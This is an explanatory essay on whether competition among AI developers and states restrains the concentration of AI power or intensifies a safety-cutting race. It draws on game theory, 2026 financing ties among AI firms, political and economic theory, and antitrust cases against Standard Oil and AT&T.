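# Does rivalry among powerful companies and states check the concentration of AI power, or speed up the AI race?

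## What is the disagreement, and who are the rivals?

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and capital. They also fight publishers in court and regulators over new rules, and the US and Chinese governments each want their own industry to lead. People who study AI disagree about how these conflicts affect everyone else. Some think the conflicts protect the public, because no party can dominate while others have the means to resist. Others think they push every party to build faster and spend less on safety.

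Supporters of rivalry distrust good intentions as a check on power. A company or government that nobody can stop may behave well for years, but the public depends on its current leaders and their successors choosing to continue. With several rivals, customers and employees can leave one company for another, and competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures and the money to pay lawyers. This can work even if no rival cares about the public, as long as each wants to avoid being at another's mercy.

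The case against relying on rivalry is that it pushes developers to cut corners on safety. If the winner of the AI race takes most of the profit, or gives its country a military advantage, then time spent on testing gives competitors a chance to get ahead. Even a cautious developer who expects others to cut corners can decide to do the same, because it thinks the world is better off if it wins. Adding competitors does not spread the risk if a single badly built system could harm everyone. And if one party wins by a wide margin, rivalry will have produced the dominance that its defenders feared.

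One can worry about both concentrated power and a faster AI race. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the economics of large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn that if AI comes to match people at all mental work, a concentrated market would probably bring its owners an "unprecedented accumulation of power". They also warn that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research.

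The same rivalry can keep prices down and put people in danger. Suppose two bus companies run the same route and collect fares at the stops. Neither can double its fare without losing passengers to the other. But each driver also gains by reaching the next stop first, so the drivers speed and pull away while people are still climbing on. A merger would stop the speeding but bring back high fares. A timetable for both companies would stop the speeding and preserve the competition over fares, though somebody would have to write and enforce it. Such a timetable is a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or a duty of safety that binds every competitor.

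Korinek and Vipra found that in late 2024 each of the four top-ranked AI developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under twenty months. Customers plainly gained, but the release dates alone cannot show whether the releases were also hasty. By 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators to exempt them from antitrust law, the law against monopolies and against agreements between competitors that restrain trade, so that they could slow development together. The companies presented the exemption as a way to end a race, while the Trump administration saw it as an attempt by established companies to strengthen their position.

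### Contests and countervailing power

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide matters for everyone else, and nobody can stop or remove them. A company with most of a market has far less power than that, because it still answers to courts, tax authorities and its own suppliers. The worry about AI is that a sufficiently capable system might let its owner stop answering to them.

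Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less safety work, than one would if rivals were not doing the same. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without that pressure, so a quick release is weak evidence of racing. The company may simply have impatient customers. A lead is how far the most advanced developer or state is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. A developer six months ahead can use some of that time for testing, but it can also use it to extend its lead.

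Much of the disagreement comes from treating all rivalry as the same. In a contest, the parties seek the same prize, and coming first is worth more than coming second. Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability, are in a contest, and so are the United States and China. Countervailing power, a term from the economist J. K. Galbraith, is the ability of a strong party to check the power of whoever it bargains with. That party might be a supplier, a customer or a union. Courts, regulators and other industries with opposed interests can also check power.

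The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles. It wants payment and control over its work but gains nothing from building a frontier model sooner. A regulator is in a similar position. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, moved to investigate AI developers over possible harms to consumers (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The news came a day after the heads of leading technology companies signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

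A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what one side would do if the other slowed down. A frontier developer would have a chance to win if its competitor paused, while a newspaper would have no reason to speed up if its opponent did.

Some parties fall on both sides of this distinction. The US government, for example, regulates AI companies at home and competes with China abroad. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described Trump as obtaining safety promises from developers while treating American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. When such a government must choose between restraining its companies and keeping them ahead, its interests are no longer clearly opposed to theirs.

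### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of a race is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. In the AI version, two developers, A and B, each choose between working carefully and racing. Each box in the table shows A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

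| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. A promise to be careful does not help unless somebody can enforce it, because each side still gains by breaking it.

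This result depends on the numbers in the table. If two racing developers would probably cause a disaster that ruins them both, the bottom-right box holds 0 and 0, and a developer facing a racing rival does better to stay careful, since it gets 1 instead of 0. If racing against a careful rival brings only 2, instead of the 4 in the table, a developer who trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to race, and the only remaining problem is whether the two can trust each other. People who disagree about whether AI developers are "in a race" often disagree, without saying so, about which of these tables is right.

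The table leaves out the public, which matters because the same payoffs can describe a rivalry that helps the public or one that harms it. If "careful" meant charging a high fare and "races" meant charging a low one, the bus companies would still undercut each other, and both would earn less than if they had kept fares high. But passengers would gain what the companies lost, and antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to avoid that competition. When the companies compete by cutting safety instead, they again both end up worse off, but the passengers are also put in danger.

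### The companies in December 2026

The signatories of the White House accord are a fair list of the leading American AI companies. Basu names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes Gemini. Meta owns Facebook. Elon Musk founded xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI models run on.

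Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), a private placement of shares had brought the total to about $119.5 billion by early December, and OpenAI had lowered the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024.

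Developers need this money mainly for computing capacity, or compute. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to a draft prospectus reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It has promised to spend $518 billion on compute over about a decade. It made nearly all of those deals within eleven months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. After Google announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that this might make Anthropic's lead "fleeting".

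Chinese developers trail the American frontier by some months, and they publish the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra already ranked models from Zhipu AI, 01 AI and Qwen close behind the American leaders. Open-weight models limit how far a leading company can exploit its position, because a customer who is refused service or charged double can switch to a model that is currently only a few months behind.

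### Why costs favour concentration

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency towards concentration to the cost of making a model. Training one is a large expense that comes before the first sale, while answering a customer's question afterwards costs little. A developer with more customers can spread the training cost more thinly, which is an economy of scale. One trained model can also write code, summarise contracts and plan holidays, so a developer that enters a new line of business can reuse what it has already paid for, which is an economy of scope. The cost of entry also keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used for frontier models had grown about fourfold every year for fifteen years. If costs rise faster than the market grows, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

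Korinek and Vipra also describe a mechanism peculiar to AI, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write software and do research, so the company with the best model may build the next one faster. In the extreme case, the leader gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Of all the forces they describe, this one most directly turns a lead into concentrated power. It is also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because the models that matter are the ones a company has not released.

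Vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of production. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing capacity, trains models and puts them into its own email and office software. An integrated company can save money and pass the savings on, but it can also withhold something its rivals need. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra wrote that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and already working on competing models, could use this leverage to "strangle" its partner.

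The figures for 2026 support part of this account, since no single company has come to dominate the industry. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models powered about 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, including spending on Microsoft products that ran on them. By June 2026 Axios put Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI lost its lead within three years, which is hard to reconcile with a strong early-mover advantage.

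Korinek and Vipra had left open whether investment or demand would grow faster. At Anthropic, demand grew faster between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that the company's compute and infrastructure costs fell over that period from about twice its revenue to 55 per cent of it, as half-year revenue reached $16.3 billion.

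They seem right about the cost of staying at the top. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts for AI computing power. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of the total, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, in third place, for $70.9 billion. The tally counts contracts at face value, including sums that buyers may never spend, and it is a poor measure of companies such as Google that build for themselves. Even if actual spending is much lower, few newcomers could sign contracts on this scale. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra cited xAI, which reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding, as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, but the amount required has since grown enormously.

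### Rivals who supply and own one another

The same few companies are Anthropic's competitors, suppliers, shareholders and lenders. The table draws on the minimum payments Sean reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Zinner's reading of the financing terms, and the contracts Rijo examined in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

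| Company | What Anthropic must pay it | What it has put into Anthropic, or promised | Its own business in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | $10.0bn of shares in 2026; up to $20bn more on conditions | Gemini models, chips, cloud |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | $5.0bn of shares in 2026; $6.2bn of older loans; up to $15bn more on conditions | Chips, cloud |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Owns shares | Early investor in OpenAI; own models, cloud |
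| Broadcom | Rent on leased equipment | Up to $42bn of credit to cover that rent | Chips |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, reports that Nvidia, Google and the chip manufacturer TSMC were also among the share sale's cornerstone investors, the large buyers who commit in advance. Two years earlier, OpenAI had insisted that its own investors, including Nvidia, not invest in rival developers.

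OpenAI depends on suppliers too, though it has published no prospectus and the terms are less clear. According to AIStockWire, it owes about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. The danger Korinek and Vipra saw in 2024, of one cloud company dominating one developer, has eased because these ties have become less exclusive. OpenAI now has a second large supplier, and Microsoft has a second large developer as a customer.

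Outsiders have trouble seeing all the ties between AI companies and their partners. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen ties, only four of which were named on both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, which the prospectus doesn't name. FTC staff published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2025, before most of the contracts above existed (FTC, 2025).

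These ties bear on the claim that the rivals check each other, but they do not put the suppliers in charge of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. The agreements with Google and Amazon also cap their stakes at 14.99 per cent and 12 per cent respectively, although each investor can waive its own cap.

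The bigger problem is mixed motives. Google competes with Anthropic for customers, but it also gains when Anthropic's shares rise and expects Anthropic to pay it well over $100 billion. If Google learned that Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, it would have a reason to speak up as a competitor but also a reason to keep quiet as a shareholder. The contracts don't prove that Google or Amazon holds back, but they make both suppliers less reliable checks on Anthropic than purely hostile rivals would be.

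The contracts also make slowing down expensive. Part of Google's further financing depends on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's arrives in stages as new computing capacity comes into use. A developer that paused for a year would still owe its minimum payments, while the money from its backers might stop. These ties can therefore weaken rivals' checks on each other without reducing the pressure to race, and may well increase that pressure.

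Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that builds the rival Grok models, is the oddest case. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity built on Nvidia chips. At full delivery, it would pay about $3.1 billion a month, roughly four-fifths of its average monthly revenue in its best quarter of early 2026. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, which will give SpaceXAI real power to stop a competitor by taking away a large block of its computing capacity. But SpaceXAI is competing in the same race and would have its own reasons for choosing when to use that power.

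## How is conflict among the powerful supposed to protect everyone else?

The case for relying on rivals' self-interest rather than their goodwill is much older than AI. Its classic statement is James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison thought written limits on each branch of government would fail unless members of the other branches had both the legal means and a personal motive to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He therefore argued that members of one branch should have little say over who sits in another or what they earn, since a judge whose salary the legislature can cut is independent only in name. He believed that people used rival interests to make up for missing virtue in private life as well as in public life.

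Madison attached two qualifications that people who borrow the argument often drop. He called dependence on the people the primary control on government, and treated rivalry as an extra precaution. He also denied that rivals balance each other naturally. He expected the legislature to dominate, so the Constitution had to split it into two houses and strengthen the president. Markets have no such designer, and nothing automatically splits up a company that pulls ahead of its rivals.

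J. K. Galbraith carried the idea into economics in *American Capitalism* (1952), in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Economists had long assumed that competition restrains sellers, because a mill that overcharges for cloth loses its customers to another mill. But by the mid-twentieth century, a few firms dominated many American industries and had mostly stopped undercutting one another. Galbraith argued that countervailing power had replaced competition as the main restraint. The profits from market power gave a firm's buyers, suppliers and workers a reason to organise, both to defend themselves and to take a share. As late as the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour shift every fortnight. Galbraith believed that the steel companies' power eventually produced a union strong enough to end such treatment.

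The political scientist Robert Dahl made the democratic version of this argument, known as pluralism. He called a system in which many groups compete for influence a polyarchy, and defended it, according to an Oxford handbook entry on *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, as a way of ensuring that nobody has unchecked power to decide. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of the city of New Haven, Dahl found plenty of inequality, but it was "dispersed" and not "cumulative", terms The American Prospect quotes from the book. Some people had money, others had votes or social standing, and an advantage in one did not bring the rest. AI threatens this part of pluralism most directly, because a company that could turn computing power into research, persuasion, legal work and labour would hold several of these resources at once.

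### How the protection is supposed to work

The simplest protection is having an alternative. A customer with a second supplier can refuse a bad offer, and a seller who knows this will often improve the offer before the customer leaves. Galbraith describes how large retailers used this threat deliberately. They placed orders big enough for a manufacturer to plan its production around, then kept the manufacturer unsure whether the orders would continue. If that failed, they could make the goods themselves.

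Galbraith thought the threat stopped working altogether when demand outran supply, because a seller with a queue of buyers has no need to please any one of them. Anthropic's promise to pay three cloud companies whether or not it uses their capacity looks like a deal from such a market. Sellers can also escape the threat by owning the route to the customer, as the car and oil companies of Galbraith's day did.

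Rivals can also expose each other's lies. A company that competes with a liar usually has the expertise to spot the lie, access to some of the evidence and a commercial reason to publish it. Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against monopolies, applies this to regulators in *Podcasting "Regulatory Capture"* (2022), on his blog Pluralistic. He argues that if hundreds of internet providers were competing fiercely, a bitter rival would be ready to correct any company that misled the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). But exposure works poorly on faults that rivals share, because if every developer skips the same safety test, none of them gains by drawing attention to it.

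An individual with a good case against a very large company may be unable to pay for years of litigation, but a rival or a large customer can. Their lawsuit can force the company to hand over internal documents, and a judgment may set a rule that helps people who never sued. Others may get neither benefit, though, because the parties can settle early, keep the documents sealed and leave the law as it was.

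Lobbying is supposed to protect the public because opposing groups cancel each other out. The economist Gary Becker modelled this in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). One group lobbies for a subsidy and another lobbies against the tax that would pay for it. Suppose the tax raises $100. Taxpayers lose more than that, say $120, because they also change how they work and spend to avoid it. The recipients gain less than $100, say $90, because the subsidy leads them to do things they would not otherwise have chosen. The taxpayers would spend up to $120 to block the transfer, and the recipients only up to $90 to get it. The gap widens as a policy becomes more wasteful, so if the two groups are about equally good at lobbying, the most wasteful policies should lose.

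Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, point out that Becker treated lobbying as a cost to the groups but not to society. The economist Gordon Tullock counted it as waste, because the lawyers and lobbyists could have been doing something useful. If each side in the example spends $50, the two sides together use up $100, whoever wins.

The evidence for Becker's model is also mixed. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando tested it on pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to costs and benefits, as Becker assumed, but Ando found no evidence that they adjusted their efforts strategically to each other's, which is the competition the model needs. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, gives a reason why wasteful policies might survive anyway. Farmers may prefer price supports to a cheaper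 cash payment because price supports keep more people in farming, which keeps the farm vote strong.

A sector with many firms may also fail to agree on what to ask for. The main part of Doctorow's argument is that competition pushes prices down, leaving firms less money for politics, and that the firms want different things, so they can't pool that money behind one programme. A concentrated sector has both the profits and the unity. In another Pluralistic post, Doctorow adds that when four or five companies run an industry, nearly everyone qualified to regulate it has worked for one of them.

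Doctorow's main example is the repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had been a lawyer for the provider Verizon. The agency received 22 million public comments in one round, including millions in the names of people who had not sent them. Investigators later traced fake comments to a firm paid by cable and telephone companies. Doctorow says the FCC was too weak to check the industry's claims. But the example weakens his argument in one respect, because the repeal also had rich opponents with a real interest in the outcome. Google, Facebook and Netflix belonged to a trade association that opposed it, and they still lost because the official deciding the matter had already taken a side.

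Galbraith and Doctorow also want different things from an industry. Galbraith thought that small firms were a poor defence against large ones. In housebuilding, his example, thousands of small builders competed fiercely and still paid high prices to powerful suppliers of materials. Doctorow wants companies small enough for a regulator to overpower. One can accept both points by wanting an industry to have many firms and to face strong parties outside it. In frontier AI, the cost of training makes it hard to have many firms.

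### Buterin on why the old limits have weakened

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes the common fears of big business, big government and the big mob, and asks what used to stop any of them from growing without limit. If an organisation with twice the resources can make more than twice the progress, its advantage should compound every year until it controls everything.

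Buterin names two forces that prevented this. The first was diseconomies of scale: large organisations suffered from internal quarrels, slow communication and the difficulty of acting over long distances. The second was diffusion, the spread of advantages to others. Workers changed jobs and took their skills with them, poorer countries learned from what they bought, and competitors took products apart to see how they worked.

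He thinks technology has weakened both forces. Automation lets a few people run an operation that once needed thousands, so they have fewer employees to coordinate and fewer who might object. Software companies can sell the use of a product worldwide without letting customers inspect or change it. A factory that bought a steam engine could take it apart, but a customer who queries a closed AI model learns little about how to build one. Faster progress also lets a leader move on before others catch up.

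Buterin mainly proposes that governments and communities force more diffusion. His examples are the European Union's requirement of a common USB-C charging port, China's demands that foreign companies transfer technology, and American efforts to ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He suggests higher taxes on more proprietary products. He also favours what Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability, building products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, such as an independent app for reading a social network. Because spreading powerful technology also spreads the means to do harm, he pairs these measures with investment in defensive technology.

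Buterin explains better than Madison or Galbraith why a balance that held in the past might not hold for AI. His remedies are harder to assess. China's technology transfers helped Chinese companies catch up, but they also strengthened a very powerful state, so spreading technology from one powerful actor can strengthen another. Requiring developers to share their advances could either ease or intensify an AI race, because they would have less to gain from arriving first but also a shorter lead and less time for testing.

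### Who gets left out

All of these mechanisms need somebody to be organised, and the public mostly isn't. Early pluralists did not worry about this. The political scientist David Truman held that groups form more or less spontaneously when people share a grievance, as Walker (1983) recounts in *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*. The economist Mancur Olson showed why they often don't. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry summarising his theory, he includes both the pluralists and Galbraith among those who took organisation for granted.

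Olson argued that the larger a group is, the less reason each member has to work for a shared benefit. If two identical firms would both gain from a tax break, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying for it, which may well be worth paying for. In a group of a million people, each gets a millionth, and would get it whether or not they had contributed, so it makes sense for each to leave the work to others. Olson observed that no major country has a consumer organisation that most consumers belong to. The same is true of taxpayers, the unemployed and the poor. Large groups can overcome the problem by rewarding or punishing members individually, as unions did when they made membership a condition of employment, but people with money and position find this easier.

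In Galbraith's example, shoppers never had to organise against food manufacturers, because chain stores bargained on their behalf without meaning to. The stores passed on the savings because anyone with a little capital could open a shop and take trade from a chain that kept its prices high. Mass movements for civil rights and the environment also grew larger than one would expect from Olson's reasoning. Still, a proxy protects the public only where their interests coincide. A business that buys AI services will bargain for low prices and reliable answers, but it has much less reason to bargain over a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm people who are not its customers.

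The sociologist C. Wright Mills doubted that the powerful were really opponents. In *The Power Elite* (1956) he argued that the heads of America's corporations, armed forces and federal government formed one group. They came from similar backgrounds, moved between each other's institutions and understood each other's needs. Mills agreed that interest groups fought in Congress, but he thought those fights took place at a middle level of power and that the largest decisions, such as those over war, were made above it.

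Dahl's New Haven study was partly a reply to this kind of claim. He traced decisions about urban renewal, schools and party nominations, and found that different people had influence in each. This is better evidence of who holds power than school ties are. But one city is weak evidence about national decisions, and counting the winners of open disputes misses any question that the powerful have agreed not to raise. *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 study that Doctorow cites, found that ordinary citizens tend to get the policies they favour when wealthy citizens happen to favour them too. This supports Mills on who has influence, but not on whether the rich form a single group.

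Even sincere opponents can want the same bad rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote that he had gone to Washington to talk regulators out of costly rules and was surprised to find that some of the regulated companies were afraid he would succeed. His title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives them a respectable purpose, while bootleggers support them because they profit from selling illegal liquor when the legal sellers are closed.

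An AI licence that only rich developers could afford would fit the pattern, with safety campaigners as the Baptists. The Trump administration made a version of the same charge when it accused AI companies of "moat-digging" for requesting an antitrust exemption. But Yandle's theory explains how a rule wins support, not whether the rule is good. Drunkenness may be a real problem even if bootleggers profit from restrictions on alcohol sales. A better test is whether the rule could achieve its purpose while benefiting incumbents less, and the companies it would shut out have a strong incentive to investigate that.

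Rivals can also cooperate in ways that harm the public. Olson expected two large firms to bargain until they reached the result that was best for both of them, which might be a high price or a favourable law. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that when people of the same trade meet, the conversation ends in "a conspiracy against the public". According to Hillman and Ursprung, Becker himself noted that competing lobbies have reason to cooperate and spend less. They can do so without the agreement of any third party.

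Even when powerful companies fight to the end, ordinary people may be no better off. In an interview with The Wire, Doctorow says that entertainment companies have persuaded many artists that technology companies are robbing them, while other artists have learned to blame the entertainment companies. Artists' share of the income has fallen in the meantime. In Chicago Booth's *Taylor Swift, Ticketmaster, and Chokepoint Capitalism*, he says this happens because copyright gives creators little power when their work has only a few buyers. A writer who wins a new right may have to sign it over to get published.

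### When to expect protection

The mechanisms and the objections to them suggest four conditions that one can check in a particular conflict.

Conflict among powerful parties protects everyone else only if their interests are opposed on the point that matters to the public. Disliking each other or competing for customers isn't enough. Two developers may compete on price, for example, while neither wants an outside inspector. To judge whether the parties' interests are opposed, one can look at whether they lobby for the same rules, whether one owns shares in the other, and whether either would gain by revealing the other's misconduct.

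Rivals must also be of comparable strength. Madison wanted each branch's means of defence to match the danger of attack, which does not require equal size. A newspaper is far smaller than a technology company but may be able to pay to see a lawsuit through to judgment. The weaker party must be able to inflict a loss large enough that the stronger one would change its behaviour to avoid it, and must be able to survive the retaliation.

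For conflict among the powerful to protect everyone else, some forum, such as a court, legislature or regulator, must be able to obtain evidence and make decisions that the losing side obeys. A good sign is a recent decision that a powerful party carried out despite a large loss. The FCC had the legal authority to bind internet providers, but in Doctorow's account it lacked the independence and staff to use that authority well. The United States and China have no court above them that could enforce a limit on AI.

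Finally, the public needs some way to benefit from the result. Galbraith's shoppers benefited because shops competed with each other. A lawsuit might set a precedent or force the release of documents, and a legislature could pass a rule that also protects people who did not lobby for it. If one company pays another on secret terms, the public gets none of these benefits, however bitter the dispute was.

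## What does antitrust history show about rivals as a check?

American antitrust law lets competitors take a powerful company to a court that can demand evidence and issue orders. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market by shutting competitors out, though a company may lawfully dominate by selling something better. Federal agencies, state governments and injured competitors can all sue, and a competitor that wins receives three times its losses. The exemption AI companies have requested would lift the same Act's limits on cooperation between competitors.

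### Standard Oil and the independent refiners

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil grew by controlling oil transport. In late 1871 railway and oil interests created the South Improvement Company to end a price war between three railways and limit refining. American refineries could then process 40,000 barrels a day for a market of 16,000. Members would have received secret discounts on freight, plus a payment whenever a competitor shipped oil. Independent producers and refiners protested, and Pennsylvania suspended the company's charter within months, before it had shipped a barrel. By then Rockefeller had bought most of the competing refineries in Cleveland.

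The independents wanted equal freight rates and access to pipelines, and kept complaining for another thirty years. Their best advocate was the journalist Ida Tarbell, an independent oilman's daughter, whose history of Standard Oil ran in a popular magazine from 1902. The federal government sued the company in 1906. A trial court ordered it split into 34 parts, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1911. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received shares in the successor companies, so the ruling divided control of the industry but left its profits with the same people.

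The public may have gained faster progress in oil technology. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in oil-related fields with those in neighbouring fields. The two groups had followed similar trends since 1895, but from 1913 the oil-related fields pulled ahead by an average of 14.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 24.6). The early records are thin, so the study counts a field as oil-related if the word "oil" appeared in its patents in the 1930s, which could favour fields that were going to grow anyway. Cars were also creating new demand for petrol in those years, and Standard Oil had already lost part of the market to companies drilling in Texas.

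### AT&T and the companies it would not connect

Until 1984 AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85 per cent of local telephone service in the United States, about 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of telephone equipment. MCI, a much smaller company, could carry long-distance calls by microwave, but it could reach people's homes only through AT&T's local lines, and AT&T refused to connect it. Makers of telephones and switches had similar trouble. Kauper (2009), who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division when it sued AT&T, recalls in *The AT&T Case* that even managers of AT&T's own local companies complained that they could not attach other manufacturers' equipment.

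MCI took its grievances to Congress, the FCC and state regulators, with little success. FCC officials told Kauper that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that the only people who fully understood it worked there. His division struggled to hire outside economists because so many had ties to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. In March 1974 MCI filed its own antitrust suit, and in November the Justice Department sued to break AT&T up. Kauper says people still dispute how much MCI influenced that decision. In 1980 a jury awarded MCI damages that came to $1.8 billion after tripling, but a second trial reduced the sum to about $113 million.

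The government's case against AT&T went to trial in 1981, and AT&T agreed to settle in January 1982. It gave up its local companies, which became seven independent firms required to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. These firms soon bought more of their equipment from other suppliers. AT&T's manufacturing arm had supplied 92 per cent of the Bell System's equipment in 1982, and its share had fallen to 58 per cent by 1986.

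Watzinger and Schnitzer's main study measures the change in invention by comparing patenting in 232 fields of technology where Bell had at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit with patenting in 6,144 closely related fields where it had fewer. Patenting in the two groups moved together until 1982. After that, American inventors filed 19.0 per cent more patents in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (7.0 to 31.1), or about 1,065 extra a year. Companies unconnected with Bell produced the increase, and those that already held patents accounted for nearly two-thirds of it.

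One study estimated the break-up's effect on Bell itself by comparing its patents with a composite of IBM's, Kodak's and General Electric's, weighted to match Bell's record before 1982. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the composite, a difference of 24 per cent, but more patents that other inventors went on to cite heavily. Companies can file more patents without inventing more, but research spending in the industry also rose, from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales. The result also holds when software and data patents, which new rules had encouraged at about the same time, are excluded.

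In an earlier settlement, in 1956, AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that inventors built on those patents for years afterwards, but only outside telecommunications. Inside the industry, companies could use the patents but still needed AT&T's permission to reach customers, so sharing the technology did little there until they gained access to AT&T's lines.

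Kauper believes the case also made long-distance calls cheaper and encouraged other countries to open their telephone markets. He admits he doesn't know whether a milder remedy would have done as well.

The main benefit found in all this research is faster invention, which makes the findings hard to apply to AI. Bell Labs had invented an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret for fear that people would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. Five years after the break-up, the head of Bell Labs said that ideas were becoming products about 30 per cent faster, and spoke of a "greater sense of urgency". Selling a telephone sooner endangered nobody, but if an AI developer became 30 per cent faster by testing less, that increase in speed would be an argument against competition.

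### The Defense Department takes AT&T's side

The most serious threat to the government's case against AT&T came from within the government. In 1981 the Defense Department argued in a study that the country needed AT&T to remain a regulated monopoly, with one organisation planning and running the national network, so that communications would work in a disaster or emergency. It urged an end to attempts to restructure the industry.

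Harold Greene, the trial judge, held a hearing on the study's origins. He found in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981) that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts. AT&T staff had attended at least three meetings, supplied a box of materials and commented on the draft. Nobody had asked any company that favoured a break-up for its views. Hardly anyone at the agency responsible claimed to have the skills to check the data. Greene admitted the study as evidence but gave it less weight, and described the officials' conduct as "direct cooperation with a defendant" that their own government was suing.

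He did not think AT&T had invented the department's opinion, which went back to at least 1956, when similar concerns had helped AT&T settle an earlier case on easier terms. The study discussed national defence in general, and Greene's account of it names no foreign rival. Still, during the Cold War, military officials had sincere reasons to prefer a single dependable supplier, which made them allies of a monopolist. AI companies now make a related argument about China when they oppose regulation.

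The department nearly succeeded. According to Kauper, the secretaries of defense and commerce publicly called for dropping the case, and a cabinet task force recommended that President Reagan dismiss it. The attorney general would probably have done so, but he had recused himself. That left the decision to William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, who refused to drop the case. The White House chief of staff worried about how a presidential order to dismiss it would look so soon after Watergate. Greene then ruled that the government had shown violations of the law, which made a dismissal much harder to defend. MCI had money and a good case, but it could not affect any of this. With a different attorney general, AT&T would probably have stayed whole.

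### Microsoft, and rivals who make peace

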